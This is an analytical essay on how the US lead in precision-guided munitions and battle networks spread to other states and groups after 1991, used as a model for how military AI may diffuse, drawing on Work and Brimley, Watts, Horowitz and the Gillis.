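# The end of the US monopoly on precision-guided munitions as a model for how military AI spreads

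## Guided munitions and Work and Brimley's 2014 forecast

A guided munition, also called a precision-guided munition (PGM), is a bomb, shell, missile or torpedo that corrects its course towards the target after launch. Guided munitions were first used in combat in 1943, but they became central to a distinct way of fighting in the Gulf War of 1991. For about two decades afterwards, the United States was almost the only country to fight this way. In January 2014, Robert Work and Shawn Brimley, two defence analysts in Washington, argued in *20YY* that this near-monopoly was eroding, and that robotic and autonomous weapons would come next and spread faster. Work joined the Pentagon's leadership a few months later and built a programme on the idea.

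Using guided weapons as a precedent for military artificial intelligence raises two easily confused questions: who can obtain a technology, and who can fight effectively with it. A militia can acquire a guided missile and hit a ship near the shore, but far fewer forces can attempt to find a fleet a thousand kilometres out and steer a missile onto it while it moves.

### What guidance changes

An unguided shell or bomb tends to miss by more the farther it travels, because small aiming errors and shifts in the wind have more time to carry it off course. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle centred on the target within which half of the munitions land. Work and Brimley give a CEP of 3,300 feet, about a kilometre, for the bombs that American B-17s dropped in the Second World War. A commander with such inaccurate weapons either uses a great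 many of them or moves in close and accepts the losses.

Guidance makes artillery shells much more accurate. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) reports that an unguided 155 mm shell has a circular error probable (CEP) of 260 m at a range of 30 km, meaning that half of the shells land within 260 m of the aim point. The US Army was then developing a satellite-guided kit that screws into the nose of an ordinary shell, at a target price of under $3,000. The kit reduces the CEP to 30 m, which is less than the shell's lethal radius of 50 m.

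To turn those numbers into odds, suppose that shells scatter around the aim point in a circular normal distribution, with standard deviation σ in each direction. The chance that one shell lands within a distance R is then 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²). The CEP is the distance at which that chance equals one half. That fixes σ, and substituting it gives:

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

With a lethal radius R of 50 m, an unguided shell has about a 2.5% chance of landing close enough to kill, and a guided shell has about an 85% chance. A battery without guidance has to fire about 75 shells for the same 85% chance of landing at least one inside the radius. That number is (260/30)², the square of the improvement in accuracy, and it doesn't depend on R. So an improvement in CEP that Watts calls nearly an order of magnitude reduces the ammunition needed by nearly two orders of magnitude.

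This calculation simplifies real artillery fire, since blast and fragments travel beyond 50 m and shells from one battery share some of their errors. If the gunners care about the average number of shells that land inside the radius, it takes 34 unguided shells to match one guided shell, rather than 75, because redundant hits then count too. But on any reasonable version of the calculation, a few guns firing guided shells can do what used to take a large artillery force, with far less ammunition to haul.

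A guided weapon is about as accurate at long range as at short range, a property Work and Brimley call accuracy independent of range. Guns, ships and aircraft can therefore stay far from the enemy and from one another and still concentrate their fire on one spot. Work and Brimley concluded that a smaller force with guided weapons might defeat a much larger one without them. Watts points out, however, that longer-range guided weapons cost more. In American programme figures from the end of 2011, a kit that guides an ordinary bomb dropped fairly near its target cost about $27,000, and a long-range air-launched cruise missile cost about $1.5 million. The Pentagon planned to buy some 233,000 of the kits and 2,500 of the missiles.

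Guidance also doesn't help a crew that has the wrong coordinates, since the shell will accurately hit the wrong place. This problem is worse at long range, where the crew can't see the target. Guided weapons therefore need a battle network, which links sensors, command posts and weapons to find a target, decide on an attack and carry it out. Battle networks are older than guided weapons. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, radar stations and spotters sent reports to operations centres, which sent fighters to meet the German bombers. The network took away the attackers' surprise, but Work and Brimley note that the fighters still had to mass and fire unguided bullets at close range.

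The network a strike needs depends more on the target than on the weapon. On the first night of the 1991 war, an F-117 stealth aircraft hit a telephone exchange in Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb. The building was a fixed target, and planners knew its location. Years later, a Reaper drone controlled by satellite from Nevada might drop the same kind of bomb on a Taliban commander in Pakistan who would be gone in minutes. Watts classes the first attack as short-range precision strike and the second as long-range, or reconnaissance, strike, meaning attack through a network fast enough to hit moving or fleeting targets. Guided rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles (G-RAMM) mostly fall into the short-range class. Anyone who can buy them and read a map can use them against a port or an air base.

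### How the United States gained its lead

The US had accurate bombs before it had much of a network to support them. Between February 1972 and February 1973, the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia. Watts cites a declassified count of over 5,100 direct hits, with another 4,000 bombs achieving a circular error probable (CEP) of 25 feet, about 8 m. Most of the crews had to dive at the target and keep it in sight.

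The network grew out of the need to defend Western Europe against Soviet-led forces, which outnumbered NATO's and planned to attack in successive waves of armour. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Assault Breaker, a project to destroy the rear waves before they reached the front. An airborne radar would detect vehicles moving deep behind the lines, and missiles would release guided submunitions over them within minutes. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the scheme was feasible.

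Soviet theorists called this combination the reconnaissance-strike complex. It consisted of precision munitions, wide-area sensors, and automated command quick enough to connect them in close to real time. The theorists expected a single shot to destroy its target 60 to 90% of the time. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then head of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that conventional weapons of this kind were approaching weapons of mass destruction in their effect. The Soviet Union was badly placed to compete because its economy was failing and, by an American intelligence estimate that Watts cites, it trailed the United States by as much as a decade in digital computing.

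The first trial came against Iraq in 1991, when F-117s flew 2% of the air campaign's sorties and struck 40% of the strategic targets. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that a ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Soviet observers concluded that they had seen reconnaissance, command and strike work as a single whole for the first time. Watts, who helped write the official American survey of the air war, argues however that most of the parts were there but nobody had yet joined them into a system that could catch fleeting targets. The best evidence for his view is that American forces had almost no success against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when a launch had just revealed a launcher's position to nearby aircrews.

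It is also unclear how much a victory over Iraq could prove about these weapons. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) observe in the RAND Corporation's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* that American forces never used them against the Soviet army, the opponent they were designed to fight, and that later research has stressed the Iraqi army's structural weakness and the quality of the coalition's leadership and supply.

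By Watts's figures, guided weapons made up less than 8% of the munitions that American air forces used in the 1991 Gulf War and over 60% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The biggest change was in the number of unguided munitions, which fell from over 210,000 to under 10,000. The United States therefore built part of its lead after the 1991 war that made that lead famous, over a decade in which no other country kept pace.

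### The argument of *20YY*

Work had spent 27 years as a Marine officer, much of it in the artillery, and had served as Under Secretary of the Navy. In January 2014 he was running the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Brimley directed research. Their account of guided weapons draws heavily on Watts. He and Work had discussed the subject for a year in 2006, when both were at another think tank, so agreement between Watts's texts and Work and Brimley's is not independent confirmation.

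The title goes back to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that studies long-term military competition. In 1993 Michael Vickers drafted a paper for the office on a future in which the United States faced an enemy with guided weapons and battle networks as good as its own. The office then sponsored the Future Warfare 20XX war games, which ran from 1995 to December 2000. The designers left the year blank to avoid arguments over dates, though players generally assumed a time between 2025 and 2030. The opponent was a large power with rough parity in guided weapons, modelled on a rising China according to the later project report that Gentile and colleagues cite. Players came away expecting that nuclear weapons would keep conventional wars limited, that attackers would have the advantage over defenders, and that forces would need stealth to survive. Work and Brimley adapted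 the blank year, using "20YY" for the period after 20XX, when guided weapons have spread everywhere and unmanned and autonomous systems have become central to combat.

Their argument rests on four trends, each of which adds to the pressure from the one before:

1. Guided weapons and battle networks spread to other states and to non-state groups, and the American monopoly continues to erode.
2. Battlefields become deadlier while soldiers and crewed vehicles become dearer, so the US military shrinks. It remains better than its opponents but may no longer be large enough.
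3. Advances in computing, AI, miniaturisation and manufacturing make unmanned systems more capable, more autonomous and better value.
4. Numbers start to matter again, and because people are so expensive the numbers consist of machines.

The evidence for the cost squeeze is mostly budgetary. Compensation for each active-duty service member rose by 57% between fiscal years 2001 and 2012. Work and Brimley cite a projection that, even if growth in cost per head fell back to its historical rate, personnel could take 46% of a flat defence budget by 2021, up from 34% in 2012. Crewed equipment was also becoming more expensive, because a ship or aircraft needs stealth, long range or strong defences to survive against guided weapons. Work and Brimley concluded that the United States would not be able to replace its existing platforms one for one.

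The arithmetic is even worse for missile defence. In Work and Brimley's example, a defender fires two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, to be confident of stopping one incoming ballistic missile, for a total of $20 million to $30 million. A salvo of 50 missiles would use up 100 interceptors worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and the attacker can fire again. Work and Brimley call this a losing proposition over the long run and look to lasers, rail guns and other electric weapons with a low cost per shot. The example is a little one-sided, since they do not compare the cost of the interceptors with the price of the attacking missile or the value of what is being protected. An aircraft carrier may well be worth $30 million to save. The example does show that a defender can run out of interceptors.

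Mass also becomes important again once both sides have guided weapons, but for a new reason. An army with unguided weapons needed 75 shells because 74 of them might miss. Almost every guided weapon would hit if it arrived, so the attacker needs numbers to get through the defences. Work and Brimley expected forces to meet that need with swarms of cheap unmanned systems, built on the assumption that the enemy would destroy many of them. The swarm could survive those losses because it would lose strength gradually, whereas a force that depends on a few superb aircraft can lose a whole capability with one hit.

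Work and Brimley wrote that American dominance had "started to erode" and would "likely continue to erode", but they never called it finished. In *Arresting the Erosion of America's Military Edge*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Brimley (2015) also told senators not to overstate the case. Yet he said in the same testimony that precision munitions had spread so far that nearly any actor who wanted them could use them effectively. This seems to conflict with Watts, who wrote two years earlier that long-range precision strike was still a virtual American monopoly and asked why it had spread so slowly. Most of the conflict disappears when weapons are considered separately from the networks used to target them. Brimley's examples include Hezbollah's anti-tank and anti-ship missiles in 2006. Watts also expected such short-range weapons to spread widely and quickly, but he thought other countries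 lacked the ability to find and hit large numbers of moving targets far from home.

Work and Brimley's most important claim for military AI was that robotic weapons would spread far more rapidly than guided munitions had. Stealth, satellite navigation and computer networking came largely out of government research, much of it secret, so a rival had to steal the results or repeat the work. The technologies behind robotic warfare come mainly from companies with civilian customers. Work and Brimley also inferred from this that several countries might develop the new weapons first and that the United States could be taken by surprise. They pointed to a recent DARPA contest for rescue robots, which a Japanese team had dominated.

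Work and Brimley wrote that commercial development would make adoption both less expensive and organisationally easier. The financial claim is easy to accept because private firms pay for much of the development. The organisational claim has little support. A military that buys a cheap commercial drone still has to train pilots, rewrite doctrine and decide which branch will own it. In a passage on allies that draws on Michael Horowitz's research, they acknowledge that the organisational changes might create substantial barriers.

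The evidence Work and Brimley had for their forecast in January 2014 was solid but fairly modest. Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach American bases across East Asia, and Iran was passing increasingly sophisticated guided weapons to Hezbollah. At least 75 countries were investing in unmanned systems, and the Pentagon listed 10,964 unmanned aircraft. But people flew most of those aircraft by remote control, often in uncontested airspace, and Work and Brimley described the use of unmanned combat systems as still in its infancy. Weapons that choose their own targets were rare. They cite Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks radars without human supervision, and note that the United States had nothing comparable.

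The other claims, about swarms, growing autonomy, the return of mass and faster spread, were predictions. Work and Brimley were sure that the change would come but declined to say when. That is sensible in a planning document, but it is a problem in a forecast, because however long the change takes, the forecast can't be proved wrong. The prediction of faster spread is easier to test, because it can be compared with the record of how fast guided weapons spread.

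### The third offset

Work became Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking post, on 1 May 2014. In November the department announced what became known as the third offset strategy. An offset is a technical advantage that makes up for an enemy's strength elsewhere. According to Work, nuclear weapons had offset the Soviet Union's larger forces in the 1950s, and guided weapons and stealth had done so again from the 1970s. The third offset was directed at China and Russia. The research organisation CNA describes it as centred on AI, human-machine collaboration and autonomous unmanned systems, with the key technologies coming almost entirely from the commercial world. In remarks published in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work said that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to a new era of "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

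Work did not think buying the technology would be enough. In a definition that the Hoover Institution reproduces, the strategy was "not about technology per se" but about new operational and organisational arrangements that technology makes possible. In office, Work distinguished having a weapon from fighting well with it more sharply than he and Brimley had in their passage on commercial technology.

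People close to the project credit the 2014 paper with a large part in all this. Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, calls it the "intellectual foundation" of the third offset in her foreword to *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues, 2018). She was praising her own think tank's work, in a volume dedicated to Brimley's memory. Gentile and colleagues, who were more distant from the project but also relied heavily on interviews with participants, similarly conclude that the paper's closing section in many ways summarises what Work went on to attempt. They credit the effort with turning the department's attention towards competition with China and Russia, as the 2018 National Defense Strategy shows, and with improving the department's ties to Silicon Valley, but they thought it too early to say whether it had offset any Chinese or Russian capability.

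Work left the Pentagon in July 2017. By October 2018, when he gave an interview published in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2019), his worry had moved from guided weapons to AI. He thought China had already met its goal of catching up with the United States in AI by 2020, and that the two countries were roughly equal in computer vision, machine learning and language processing. He gave no figures for this judgement, and cited the politician's rule of always assuming you are losing the race.

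Work also tried to calm fears about autonomous weapons by separating two kinds of AI. Narrow AI chooses how to perform a task that someone has assigned, as a car does when it parks itself. General AI sets and changes its own goals, and Work said no commander would want a weapon that did that. He said the Pentagon would always seek to keep a human in the loop for lethal decisions. In 2014 he and Brimley had expected fewer cases to require a human in the loop over time, and in the interview he still held that nothing could stop weapons from becoming smarter. He doubted that international norms could restrain them, because nobody could enforce a rule against capabilities that stay hidden until someone uses them.

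The difficulty of observing military AI complicates any comparison with guided munitions. Work recalled that during the Cold War, satellites could count a country's forces, and analysts could estimate from the count how well those forces would fight. Satellites cannot see AI inside command systems and weapons, so a government may know that a rival has the technology but not learn whether the rival can fight with it until the first day of a war.

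## How precision strike spread after 1991

Work and Brimley predicted that robotic weapons would spread faster than guided munitions had. The faster guided munitions spread, the bolder that prediction was, and many American analysts of the 1990s misjudged their speed. Andrew Marshall, then head of the Office of Net Assessment, speculated in 1993 that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach" in war between major powers. Watts wrote in 2013 that American forces had not yet faced an enemy with its own precision-strike complex, and that no other country came close to matching America's ability to carry out large numbers of precision strikes in distant theatres.

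History supported the analysts' expectation that precision strike would spread quickly. Britain invented carrier aviation during the First World War, and the United States and Japan had overtaken it by the late 1930s. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, until 1949. German armoured forces overran Poland in 1939 and France in 1940, and by 1943 Soviet armour was fighting them to a standstill. Watts lists these cases to show how unusual the slow spread of precision strike is. In each case, though, rich industrial powers were arming against one another or already at war, which was not true in the years after 1991.

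### Strikes that need a network

Watts distinguishes long-range from short-range strike by whether the attacker needs a battle network that works in nearly real time, because distance is a poor guide. An F-22 flying fast and high can release a small unpowered glide bomb 70 nautical miles from its target. The two missiles in the Assault Breaker tests, which specialists at the time regarded as deep-attack weapons, could reach only 54 and 65 nautical miles.

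By that test, the F-117's attack on the Baghdad telephone exchange was short-range, even though the aircraft flew deep into Iraq. American bombers had used essentially the same targeting procedure against Germany and Japan. Watts calls the Reaper strike on a Taliban commander long-range because a satellite linked the aircraft to its crew in Nevada, but the better reason is surely that the commander could move. Even a crew a few miles away would have had to find him, decide to attack and fire before he left.

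China's DF-21D, a ballistic missile for use against ships, shows how much the network matters. In Watts's example, the missile takes about 10 minutes to reach an aircraft carrier 1,000 nautical miles away. At 30 knots the carrier can travel 5 nautical miles in that time, in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 79 square nautical miles (269 km²). In general the area is

A = π(vt)²

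where v is the ship's speed and t is the time since anyone last fixed its position. If the missile crew aimed from a report that was already 10 minutes old at launch, the area quadruples to about 314 square nautical miles. A correction that reaches the missile one minute before impact shrinks it to about 0.8, a hundredth of the original figure. The missile's own accuracy in flying to its aim point doesn't enter the formula at all.

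China's long-wave radars could track a carrier group beyond the horizon, but not precisely enough to supply such a correction, so the missile would probably depend on satellites. When Watts wrote, China had never tested the whole chain against a moving ship.

### Need, difficulty and cost

One of Watts's two reasons for the slow spread is that other countries had less need of guided munitions than the United States, which had commitments around the world and, after September 2001, fought two long wars against insurgents. Watts judged that Russia had the technical ability but lacked the money and, in Chechnya and Georgia, a pressing military reason. France and Britain also had the ability but were unwilling to pay. According to a commentary on his work that his think tank, CSBA, reproduces, American allies tended to rely on American capabilities instead, and Israel was the only other strong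 competitor in guided munitions.

The other reason is that battle networks are very hard to build and to keep working in combat. Watts's main example is the failed hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991. American special forces learned to find and strike fleeting targets in real time only after 2001, when they were targeting individual al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders. Even with the world's best-funded military and a long head start, the United States needed more than a decade after the Gulf War, and the pressure of a new war, to develop this ability.

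It is hard to tell whether countries didn't build networks because they saw no need for them or because the work was too difficult. A country that sees no need for a network doesn't try to build one, so it leaves no evidence of how difficult that would have been. If Russia, France and Britain had the technical ability, difficulty can't be the main reason they didn't build networks. The claim that networks are hard to build then rests mostly on the experience of the United States, the one country that persisted.

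In *Precision Strike*, a shorter version of his argument published by The National Interest, Watts adds that long-range weapons are expensive. This reason is weaker than the other two, because the United States mostly fought without long-range cruise missiles. They made up 3% of the more than 53,700 guided munitions it used in four air campaigns between 1991 and 2003, while guided bombs, which aircraft dropped from fairly close to the target, made up over 78%. A country copying this method could buy the bombs cheaply enough, but it would also need aircraft, tankers to refuel them, nearby bases and control of the air.

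A country that wanted to sustain precision strikes during a war would also need its own factory for guidance kits. By the ninth week of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, American forces had used about half of their roughly 10,000 satellite-guidance kits. The Pentagon raised production from 750 kits a month to 2,000 and then, with a second production line, to 5,000. A country that imported its kits would have had to ask its supplier for more in the middle of a war.

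### Competing or retreating

Need does not fully explain the spread of precision strike, because some states that had good reason to fear American air power did not copy it. *To compete or strategically retreat?* (Horowitz and Schwartz 2025) argues that a state builds the most reconnaissance-strike capability when its rivals have a moderate amount, and less when they have very little or a great deal. Scholars of weapons proliferation have mostly assumed instead that a stronger enemy makes a state arm more.

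The idea of strategic retreat comes partly from economics. A firm that is level with its competitors can gain a lot by investing, because it may pull ahead. A firm that trails far behind may spend heavily and still trail, so it does better to put its money elsewhere. Similarly, a state that retreats strategically still arms, but it looks for alternatives instead of matching its rival weapon for weapon. A companion essay, *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024), quotes Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, as saying that Iran adopted asymmetric warfare because it was at a technological disadvantage. American officials had hoped for such decisions. Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official under Donald Rumsfeld, wanted potential adversaries to conclude that "you cannot succeed there".

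To test the theory, Horowitz and Schwartz tracked what countries acquired between 1980 and 2017 in eight categories: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighter aircraft, submarines, satellites, precision-guided munitions, and assets for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They scored how advanced a country's systems were, using features such as range, payload and speed, but not how many it had. States whose rivals had moderate capabilities had more than twice the capability of states whose rivals had very low or very high capabilities. The pattern held for narrower measures and for broader ones that approximate general military power. The United States had a strong lead from at least the late 1980s.

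The doubling is a difference between groups of countries, and its cause is harder to establish. Rivals are often neighbours with similar incomes, and they arm in response to each other, so two middling neighbours could end up with similar scores without either making the calculation the theory describes. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. The scoring also has limits. A country with ten modern missiles can score the same as one with a thousand, and a country with good satellites, aircraft and missiles can score well without being able to connect them fast enough to hit a Scud launcher. The results are therefore better evidence about which countries can obtain the parts of reconnaissance strike than about which can fight with them.

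China fits the theory poorly. It faces the strongest rival of any country, yet it has built the most serious challenge to the American lead. It may have retreated by funding land-based missiles before bombers and carriers, but ballistic missiles are one of the eight categories, so such a retreat would raise China's score. Or it may have been arming mainly against Taiwan and its other neighbours, whose capabilities are more moderate. A tendency across many countries can hold despite an exception, but this exception matters most for the end of the monopoly. If Horowitz and Schwartz are right, the erosion of the American lead could also reinforce itself, because a smaller lead would make competing worthwhile again for states that had given up.

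### Copying a stealth fighter

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) attribute the American lead to the complexity of the weapons. They argue that imitating a foreign weapon is cheap only if the imitator can easily acquire the industrial base to use the design and the inventor's know-how leaks out. Both conditions held a century ago. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships in 1905, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

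Since then weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Much of the knowledge needed to build these weapons is unwritten and spread across large teams, so a thief can't get it by stealing the blueprints.

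Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare Imperial Germany, which quickly closed the gap with the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite foreign investment, open trade and extensive cyber-espionage. The two cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides the complexity of the weapons, but the evidence on engines is striking. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had invested more than $20 billion in aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

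He used the engines to answer the most common objection, from political scientists who thought a determined enough state would find a way to copy the technology. Horowitz, whom the article quotes among the scholars who think copying is easy, also published a response with Shahryar Pasandideh in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Gady himself raised the objection most relevant to precision strike, that China doesn't need to copy an aircraft carrier worth over $13 billion if it can threaten one with missiles that cost around a million dollars or less each.

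Mauro Gilli accepted the objection, but replied that China was building carriers, fighters and submarines anyway, so it either doubted its missiles or was wasting its money. But China could have another reason to build them. The Gillis explain in their own article that countermeasures can cancel an enemy's advantage but can't replace the platforms a country needs to project power, so a country that wants to do both will buy both. And if China can cancel the American advantage in the waters near its coast, it has ended the practical benefit of the monopoly there, whether or not its engines work. The argument from complexity is strong for stealth fighters but much weaker for missiles that only have to hit an air base.

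### Several end dates

Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, forecast that the American edge would erode as other states and non-state groups acquired precision weapons and countermeasures, and that American power projection would "diminish considerably". Watts expected guided rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles (G-RAMM) to spread within a decade. Ten countries, from Sweden to Iran, already produced such weapons, and many of those countries would sell to any state or group that could pay. Russian, Chinese and European satellites were also starting to provide navigation signals alongside the American GPS. But he expected very few countries besides China and Russia to field networks able to hit moving targets at long range in that decade.

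Hezbollah's missiles show that the US monopoly on short-range precision weapons was over by 2006. Watts still wrote in 2013 that some G-RAMM weapons would "eventually" reach groups such as Hezbollah, which had already happened.

Iran was on Watts's 2013 list of producers. In September 2019 it showed that it could hit a distant fixed target when it struck the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq (NDU Press, 2020). Because an oil plant doesn't move, the attack required accurate weapons and good coordinates but no elaborate network. Iran's stockpile has also proved hard to eliminate. In April 2026, after coalition strikes had badly damaged Iran's forces, Lieutenant General James Adams, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones (The Washington Times, 2026).

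Yemen's Houthis complicate Watts's scheme because their targets move. By 2020, forces in Yemen had attacked American warships with cruise missiles that Iran supplied. By late 2024, Horowitz and Schwartz report, the Houthis were attacking Red Sea shipping with Iranian attack drones and with versions they built themselves, at a cost of billions of dollars to shipping companies and the US Navy. Hitting a ship under way looks like reconnaissance strike under Watts's definition. But merchant ships follow known lanes and normally broadcast their positions, so an attacker can target them without building much of the network itself, and they are far easier targets than a warship that is trying to hide.

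Russia's acquisition of precision strike is the hardest to date. Vladimir Putin promised in 2012 to catch up, and by December 2024 Russia had deployed hypersonic missiles and launched thousands of Iranian-designed drones at Ukraine, as Horowitz and Schwartz note. These attacks show that Russia can strike fixed sites in volume, but not that it can find and hit moving targets far behind the front, the ability Watts expected it to develop. Russia's use of Iranian designs also shows that the technology can spread from a middle power to a great power.

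China responded early to the Gulf War. Andrew Erickson, a specialist on Chinese missiles, says in The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* that China's strategic rocket force began building a conventional component in the early 1990s, after American precision strike forced a rethink. Two decades later, China could still threaten mainly nearby targets. Watts cites Pentagon estimates from 2012 of 1,000 to 1,200 short-range ballistic missiles, enough to threaten Taiwan, but only 75 to 100 of the medium-range DF-21s that could reach American bases farther away. He suspected that China might fire 40 or 50 DF-21s in a single day and would struggle to replace them.

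By April 2026 China had 900 short-range missiles, 1,300 medium-range missiles and 550 intermediate-range DF-26s, which can reach Guam. These figures also come from Adams's testimony, as reported separately by The Washington Times (2026). Fired at 50 a day, the medium-range missiles alone would last almost four weeks, if all of them carried conventional warheads. So the American monopoly on precision strike against fixed bases in East Asia was already ending when Watts wrote, and it is now clearly over.

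Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, reports that China now has anti-ship versions of four ballistic missiles, the DF-17, DF-21, DF-26 and DF-27. The DF-27 has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, which covers Hawaii and part of the continental United States. The extra range makes moving ships harder to target. During a 25-minute missile flight, a carrier could move anywhere within an area of about 490 square nautical miles, so the missile would depend even more heavily on updates on the ship's position.

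In 2024 China practised strikes on targets at sea and on land and on American forces in the Pacific, according to a Pentagon assessment quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US 'increasingly vulnerable'* (2025). But War on the Rocks describes organisational and integration problems after China restructured its information and cyber forces in 2024, and no war has yet tested whether its satellites, command posts and missiles can work together against a fleet that is jamming, manoeuvring and shooting back. The weapons for long-range strikes on ships had spread to China by 2025 at the latest, but there is no public date for when China became able to use them reliably, if it has.

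China would also launch these missiles from its own territory. There is still no comparable end date for the US monopoly on the capacity that puzzled Watts in 2013, large-scale reconnaissance strike in theatres far from home. Adams described the Chinese military in 2026 as still improving its ability to project power globally.

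## Adoption-capacity theory and its application to AI

China owns missiles that can reach a moving aircraft carrier, but it may not yet be able to fight with them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a general explanation for such gaps. To adopt a new way of fighting, an armed force needs money to buy or build the equipment, and it must change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz calls its ability to meet both demands adoption capacity.

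### Money and organisation

The theory covers major military innovations, which Horowitz defines as large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new device doesn't count until someone develops a way of fighting based on it. The spread begins at what he calls the demonstration point, when the first user shows other states what the innovation can do, as the United States did at Hiroshima. *Book Review*, an essay on his book in the Yale Review of International Studies, sets out the possible responses. At home, a state can adopt the innovation or look for a way to counter it. Abroad, it can ally with or against the innovator, or become neutral.

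Financial intensity depends mainly on what each unit costs. Horowitz also treats an innovation as less demanding if the technology has civilian uses.

Organisational capital is harder to measure. Horowitz uses a force's internal documents to judge how broadly it defines its main task, and looks at how much of its budget goes to experiments. He also counts the years since the last change of regime or defeat in a major war, on the theory that organisations become more rigid with age. To judge how much organisational capital an innovation demands, he looks at how much its first user had. This can overstate the requirement if the first user was unusually flexible and a more rigid force could also have managed the innovation.

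A state adopts successfully only if it meets both demands, so spare money can't make up for an inability to reorganise. High demands of either kind slow the spread, but they favour different actors. Expensive innovations help states that are already rich and powerful. Innovations that require upheaval tend to hurt those same states, whose bureaucracies are set in their ways, and they give successful first users a longer lead. Combining the two variables gives four types:

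| Cost | Organisational change | Spread | Who gains | What the others do | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest | A rich first user that can reorganise, for a long time | Ally with the leader, counter it or drop out | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Limited by money | Existing major powers | Shelter under an ally | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Uneven | Young or flexible actors, even poor ones | Keep their old methods | Suicide terrorism |
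| Low | Low | Fastest | Nobody for long | Few need an alternative | None |

The last row is inferred from the theory, since none of Horowitz's cases tests it. His fourth case, the battlefleet, makes medium financial and organisational demands. The lack of a test case is awkward for Work and Brimley, who effectively put robotic weapons in that row when they predicted that commercial development would make adoption both cheaper and organisationally easier.

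### How Britain lost its lead in carriers

The Royal Navy introduced the aircraft carrier with HMS *Furious* in 1918. The Royal Navy was also the world's best at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter aircraft for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and came to see the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. The US Navy reorganised around that idea in the Second World War, and Britain fell behind despite its money and years of experience.

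Horowitz blames the Royal Navy's attachment to the battleship, but organisation probably isn't the whole explanation. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2020), he himself says that the Americans and Japanese thought differently partly because they needed to project power across the Pacific. *Naval Air Operation*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, adds that interwar disarmament, including the Washington naval treaty's limits on carriers, hurt Britain.

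*Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020), which compares the British and American carrier programmes, raises a more basic objection. Standard theories assume that a new weapon has one proper use, and that any navy will find it if threats are pressing and its bureaucracy doesn't get in the way. The article disputes that the technology itself determines a proper use. The American use of carriers wasn't obvious at the start. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes American carrier aviation as fragile and unsure of its doctrine until combat experience transformed it. Calling the Royal Navy rigid is easier in hindsight, because the Pacific war showed what carriers could do.

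The later history supports Horowitz better, because after 1945 everyone knew what carriers could do. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China had worked on it for two decades by 2018 and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only beginning to become competent. A crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet at the same time. Both states wanted this capability and could pay for ships, so their difficulties are good evidence that having a carrier does not by itself enable a navy to fight with it.

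Most countries never tried to acquire aircraft carriers. Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* for Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes Horowitz's finding that they much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. China continues that response with its anti-ship ballistic missiles, though it is also building carriers.

Estimates of how slowly carrier warfare spread depend on what counts as adopting it. *Book Review* objects that Horowitz requires something close to an American carrier group, which excludes France and its *Charles de Gaulle*. A graded measure would rate France as close to full adoption. Estimates of how long the American monopoly on reconnaissance strike lasted have the same problem, since requiring a rival to match the American scale makes the monopoly look longer.

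### Bombs, battleships and suicide attacks

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less of a military organisation, because even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. A state can also build up a nuclear programme gradually and still gain a significant capability, which is harder with a battleship or a carrier. Horowitz expected the financial barrier to fall as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. Many states that could have built a bomb relied on the United States instead and accepted the obligations of an alliance in return.

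North Korea is a difficult case for the theory, as *Book Review* points out, because it built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies. Falling costs may explain part of this, but a government can also decide to spend far more of its income on weapons, and adoption-capacity theory doesn't predict when it will. South Korea, by contrast, abandoned its nuclear programme after the United States extended its protection, which seems to reflect a reduced need for the weapons more than a lack of capacity to build them.

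The all-big-gun dreadnought reduced Britain's naval lead by making older battleships so inferior that Britain's large existing fleet lost much of its value. Germany could then gain on Britain because it didn't have a large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

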